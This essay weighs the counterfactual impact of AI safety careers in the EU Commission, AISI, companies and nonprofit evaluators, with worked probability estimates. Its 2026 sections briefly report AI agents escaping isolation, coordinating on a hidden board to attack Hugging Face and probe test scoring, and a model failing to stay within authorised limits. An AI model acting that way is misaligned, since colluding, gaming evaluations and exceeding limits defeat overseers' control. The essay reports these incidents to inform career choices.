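*More EAs should consider working for the EU*, written by Commission insiders, claims that impact in government is often "entirely counterfactual" because the next candidate would have had very different values. That is true only if the difference in values changes what the official does and nobody else is in a position to do the same thing.

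The claim that one person makes a difference is most plausible for permanent officials in the Commission. According to the *Notice of Open Competition* (2026) from EPSO, the EU's recruitment office, their entrance competition tests reasoning, knowledge of the EU, digital skills and writing, so a candidate can pass without knowing or caring about frontier AI. If someone who does care gets a job in a unit with real discretion over AI policy, the person who would otherwise have had the job might well have used that discretion differently.

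It's much less plausible at AISI. Most people who apply for a job testing dangerous models presumably care about the danger, and AISI puts them through skills tests and several interviews, so the runner-up for a junior post is probably a good engineer with similar aims. Irving's experience suggests that senior researchers are harder to replace, because AISI struggled to recruit them.

Ministers also limit how much an official's values matter. An official who wants a strict AI law can't introduce one if the minister has refused, and neither could her replacement, so on that question it makes no difference which of them has the job. Her values matter more when a minister has a vague aim, or cares about an issue but not enough to manage the details.

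Much of the work is also shared. The European Commission's call for AI Office staff describes case teams of technical, legal and policy experts, some of whom will investigate jointly with national authorities. Suppose a specialist spots a false claim in a company's safety report, and each of her four colleagues had a 30% chance of spotting it too. If those chances are independent, the chance that all four would have missed it is:

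0.7^4 ≈ 24%

By this estimate, the team would have caught about three-quarters of her discoveries without her.

Unusual values can also make an official less effective. One commenter on the insiders' post, who has long experience of the EU institutions, said that idealists who move to less sympathetic departments face cultural friction, which can amount to harassment. Idealists are hardest to replace in these departments, because a replacement would be least likely to share their aims, but they may also find it hardest to get anything done there.

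A hire's impact may depend more on whether the post would have stayed empty than on the runner-up's values. The AI Office's data science jobs attracted more than 500 applicants in 2024 (Euronews, 2024), but a year later the office still hadn't filled the post of lead scientific adviser despite dozens of applications (Euronews, 2025). Transformer found that hiring took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. A qualified person who is willing to wait may therefore contribute something by still being available.

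The effect of an empty post is easy to calculate. Suppose there's a 20% chance that nobody else would have taken the job, and that the runner-up would otherwise have achieved 90% as much. The share that a replacement wouldn't have achieved is:

(0.2 × 1) + (0.8 × 0.1) = 28%

The counterfactual share falls to 10% if there is no risk of a vacancy and rises to 55% if the risk is 50%. The recruit's impact would be "entirely counterfactual" only if the post were certain to stay empty or the replacement were certain to achieve nothing of value. If the post would stay empty for six months before someone else filled it, the impact is partly counterfactual, because the recruit adds six months of work that nobody else would have done.

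### What company staff changed in 2026

In 2026, the clearest decisions to hold back a model came from companies. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The OpenAI staff who designed those tests, ran them and explained the results to executives probably had about as direct an effect on a company's releases as testers can have.

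But little is publicly known about who these people were or how hard they had to argue. OpenAI's executives also had other reasons to be cautious after the summer's incidents. A fault that appears repeatedly in tests would probably be found even with one fewer tester. An individual is likely to matter more when a fault is subtle, or when she has to persuade her managers to take an ambiguous result seriously.

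Anthropic's record shows how little control staff may have over a company's promises. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic's safety staff either agreed with the change or failed to prevent it, and outsiders can't tell which. Someone who worked on the original policy would have seen rivals adopt similar ones and then seen Anthropic abandon part of it.

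Yet in November Anthropic delayed training its next model. Its leaders evidently still had room to be cautious, and staff may have helped persuade them. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the most visible influence. In September he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). An engineer joining either company would have far less influence, though she might supply some of the evidence that changes an executive's mind.

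### What nonprofit staff changed in 2026

The best example of nonprofit influence is the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published reports the same day as OpenAI, 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. These findings gave governments and rival companies a better idea of what to prevent. Fixing the scoring system would help if agents were trying to exploit it, but wouldn't stop them from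 coordinating on a hidden board.

Both nonprofits have far fewer staff than OpenAI, so each investigator probably did a noticeable share of the work. An OpenAI employee with the same skills could have found the same facts, but readers would have had less reason to trust her account of her own employer. Although the nonprofits were independent, they still needed OpenAI's cooperation to see what had happened.

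It's less clear what the reports changed. Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators 17 days after the reports appeared, and they may have shown why such access was useful. But the attack and Anthropic's own incidents would also have put pressure on the companies. If the companies keep their promises, skilled evaluators will be in greater demand and each will have more to do. People who were already at METR when the attack happened were ready to investigate it, and someone who joined afterwards might be embedded in a company as an evaluator.

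### The harm a well-meaning person can do

Safety staff at a company may speed up AI development. If their work makes a model reliable enough to sell, the company can release it sooner and spend the revenue on the next one. Suppose a safety team of 100 people brings forward the release of a dangerous model by 30 days. Divided equally, that is about seven hours per person. If a replacement would have done 80% of the same work, one person taking the job brings the release forward by about an hour and a half.

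This discount is legitimate, but people often apply it to only one side of the comparison. A researcher who says that someone else would have sped up the model anyway should also accept that someone else would have made many of her safety improvements. If a replacement would have done 80% of both, her joining adds only 20% of each.

A government official can do harm by making a weak policy look adequate. 80,000 Hours warns that people in US government jobs may suggest that AI risks are under control when they aren't, or make AI safety look like the cause of one political camp. It considers the risk of accidental harm higher in these jobs than in most other AI governance careers, partly because governments are slow to reverse their mistakes.

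Narayan has said he would consider regulation if voluntary testing failed, so each useful result from AISI may give ministers another reason to wait. AISI's testers could improve the safeguards on every model they see while helping to delay a law that would have covered the rest.

AISI's directors reduced this risk when they told Burnham plainly that safety techniques had significant limitations. A tester can reduce it on a smaller scale by recording how long she had with a model and what she couldn't check. The risk is greater if ministers say only that AISI tested the model, because her confidentiality agreement may stop her from correcting them in public.

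Officials at the AI Office could cause similar harm by accepting a poor safety report, because the company could then present that acceptance as official approval. A nonprofit evaluator working inside a company may also lend credibility to a release she had too little time to examine, especially if she needs the company's goodwill to be invited back. She can limit that harm by insisting beforehand on the right to publish her findings.

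Cautious people can still have good reason to work in government. An official who disagrees with a policy can often make it less bad, and if she resigned, a colleague could carry it out anyway. But someone with little experience should be wary of a post where her mistakes would be hard to reverse, even if it looks influential.

### A law graduate and the two routes into the Commission

A law graduate who finished her degree in summer 2026 and wants to enforce the AI Act could have entered the AD5 competition for permanent officials before it closed in March. She could also have looked at the AI Office's call for contract staff, which stayed open until September.

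The insiders estimated that 5% of applicants in this competition would reach the reserve list and a third of those would get a job, or a little under 2% overall. They assumed about 25,000 applicants, as in 2019, but warned that there would probably be many more. *EPSO exam* (Batista Cabanas and Heinz, 2026) reported that more than 50,000 people were expected, which would have cut the chance of reaching the list to about 3%.

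In the end 174,727 people applied for 1,490 places, according to EPSO's *AD5 Graduates* (2026). The biggest field in the years from 2010 to 2019 for which EPSO gives figures was about 51,000. The average applicant's chance of a job is therefore:

(1,490 ÷ 174,727) × 1/3 ≈ 0.28%

That's about 1 in 350, roughly a sixth of the insiders' estimate. A graduate who prepares well should do better than the average, which includes people who drop out by skipping a test. But the insiders expected her to have a 5% chance of reaching the list, almost six times the average applicant's chance.

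Her nationality may also affect her chance of a job. Almost half of the applicants are Italian, and the Commission's hiring rules favour people from under-represented countries (Euronews' *EPSO* (2026)). An Italian who reached the list might therefore have less than a one in three chance, and someone from an under-represented country might have more.

She will also have to wait. The reasoning tests began on 9 November 2026, and EPSO has postponed the remaining tests until 2027. The 2019 competition took over two years from announcement to published list, according to The Brussels Times' *The golden gateway*. At the same pace, she would get her result in spring 2028, and she would still need to interview with a unit that had a vacancy.

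The AI Office's own call was a much better route for lawyers in general, but not for this one. Legal officers needed a master's degree in law and at least two years' relevant experience, or a bachelor's degree and three years. The experience had to be in EU digital law, competition law or product safety, and include practical work on compliance or investigations. Even the paralegal posts required two years' experience. The operations specialist posts had no fixed minimum for experience, but a new graduate would have struggled to match the job profiles.

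The call would have been worth far more to her if she'd had two or three years' experience. The Commission hasn't said how many of the 40 or so posts will go to lawyers or how many people applied. If ten are for legal officers and 500 qualified lawyers applied, roughly the number of people who applied for the data science jobs in 2024, each would have a 2% chance of a post. The odds would be as bad as in the AD5 competition only if about 3,500 had applied.

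An AD5 recruit also has to find the right unit. If she had a one in five chance of getting into one that works on frontier AI, and then stayed for 30 years, her expected time there would be:

0.28% × 0.2 × 30 years ≈ 6 days

The experienced lawyer with a 2% chance of a six-year contract could expect:

2% × 6 years ≈ 44 days

Accounting for replaceability reduces the gap between the AI Office lawyer's contribution and the permanent official's, but the lawyer's is still larger. Even if nobody else would have achieved any of what the official did, and only 28% of the lawyer's contribution would have been lost without them, the lawyer's 44 days would still count as about 12, twice the official's six.

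The graduate should probably still sit the tests, because preparing would take some evenings and passing could get her a job for life. But she shouldn't plan her career around passing. Two years at a competition law firm or a national regulator would give a graduate with a master's degree the experience the AI Office wanted. She would be too late for the 2027 posts, so she would need another round of recruitment. The first contract agents from 2024 reach their six-year limit in 2030, which should create some vacancies.

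The Commission's five-month Blue Book traineeship could also help. *More EAs should consider working for the EU* estimates that 10–20% of trainees stay on, and says that a law background and a year or two of work make an offer more likely. If she had a 15% chance of staying and a one in five chance of ending up in a relevant unit, her chance of doing both would be 3%. That is more than 50 times her chance through the AD5 competition, though it leaves out the odds of getting a traineeship.

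### An engineer with three offers

Suppose the engineer has passed the selection stage and is choosing between AISI, a company's safety team and a nonprofit evaluator. The first factor in the model is now the chance that her work bears on an important decision in the next three years. The inputs below are all invented, but they reflect some of the evidence from 2026.

| | AISI | Company | Nonprofit |
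|---|---|---|---|
| Chance her work touches an important decision | 40% | 50% | 25% |
| Change she makes to it | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Stakes, in units of good | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share a replacement wouldn't have achieved | 28% | 20% | 30% |
| Expected harm, in units | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Expected impact, in units | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The company job has the highest chance and the largest change because companies decide what to release. It has the lowest replacement figure because company salaries attract other good candidates, and the most harm because her work might speed up AI. The 28% for AISI comes from the earlier example, with a 20% chance that the post would have stayed empty. The table leaves out anything she might donate from a company salary.

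On these numbers AISI comes first, then the nonprofit, then the company. But if AISI would certainly have filled the post with someone 90% as good, its replacement figure falls from 28% to 10% and its score becomes:

(0.4 × 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.1) − 0.4 = 0.4 units

AISI drops from first place to last, and the nonprofit comes first. This slightly exaggerates AISI's fall, because a replacement would also cause some of the same harm, but correcting for that would still leave AISI last. If the post would certainly have stayed empty, AISI would score 7.6 units and easily come first.

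The model multiplies its inputs, so a proportional change in her chance of being involved in a decision, or in the size of the change she makes, would have the same effect as an equal proportional change in the replacement figure. The replacement figure deserves more attention because its plausible range is so wide. It could easily be 10% for a popular junior post and over 50% for a senior one that AISI has failed to fill.

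Before she decides, she could also ask AISI how long the post has been open, how many other candidates it would be happy to hire, and what the team will do if she declines. A manager trying to recruit her has a reason to exaggerate the shortage of candidates, so an earlier advert for the same post would be better evidence than an assurance that she is irreplaceable.

Her view of the company depends more on how much harm she expects the job to do. If she thinks its safety team barely speeds up AI, she might cut the expected harm from 2.0 units to 0.5. That would raise the company's score to 2.5, above AISI's. Someone who thinks the work speeds up AI considerably could give the same job a negative score. Two engineers with identical skills and offers could therefore make opposite choices without either making an arithmetic mistake.
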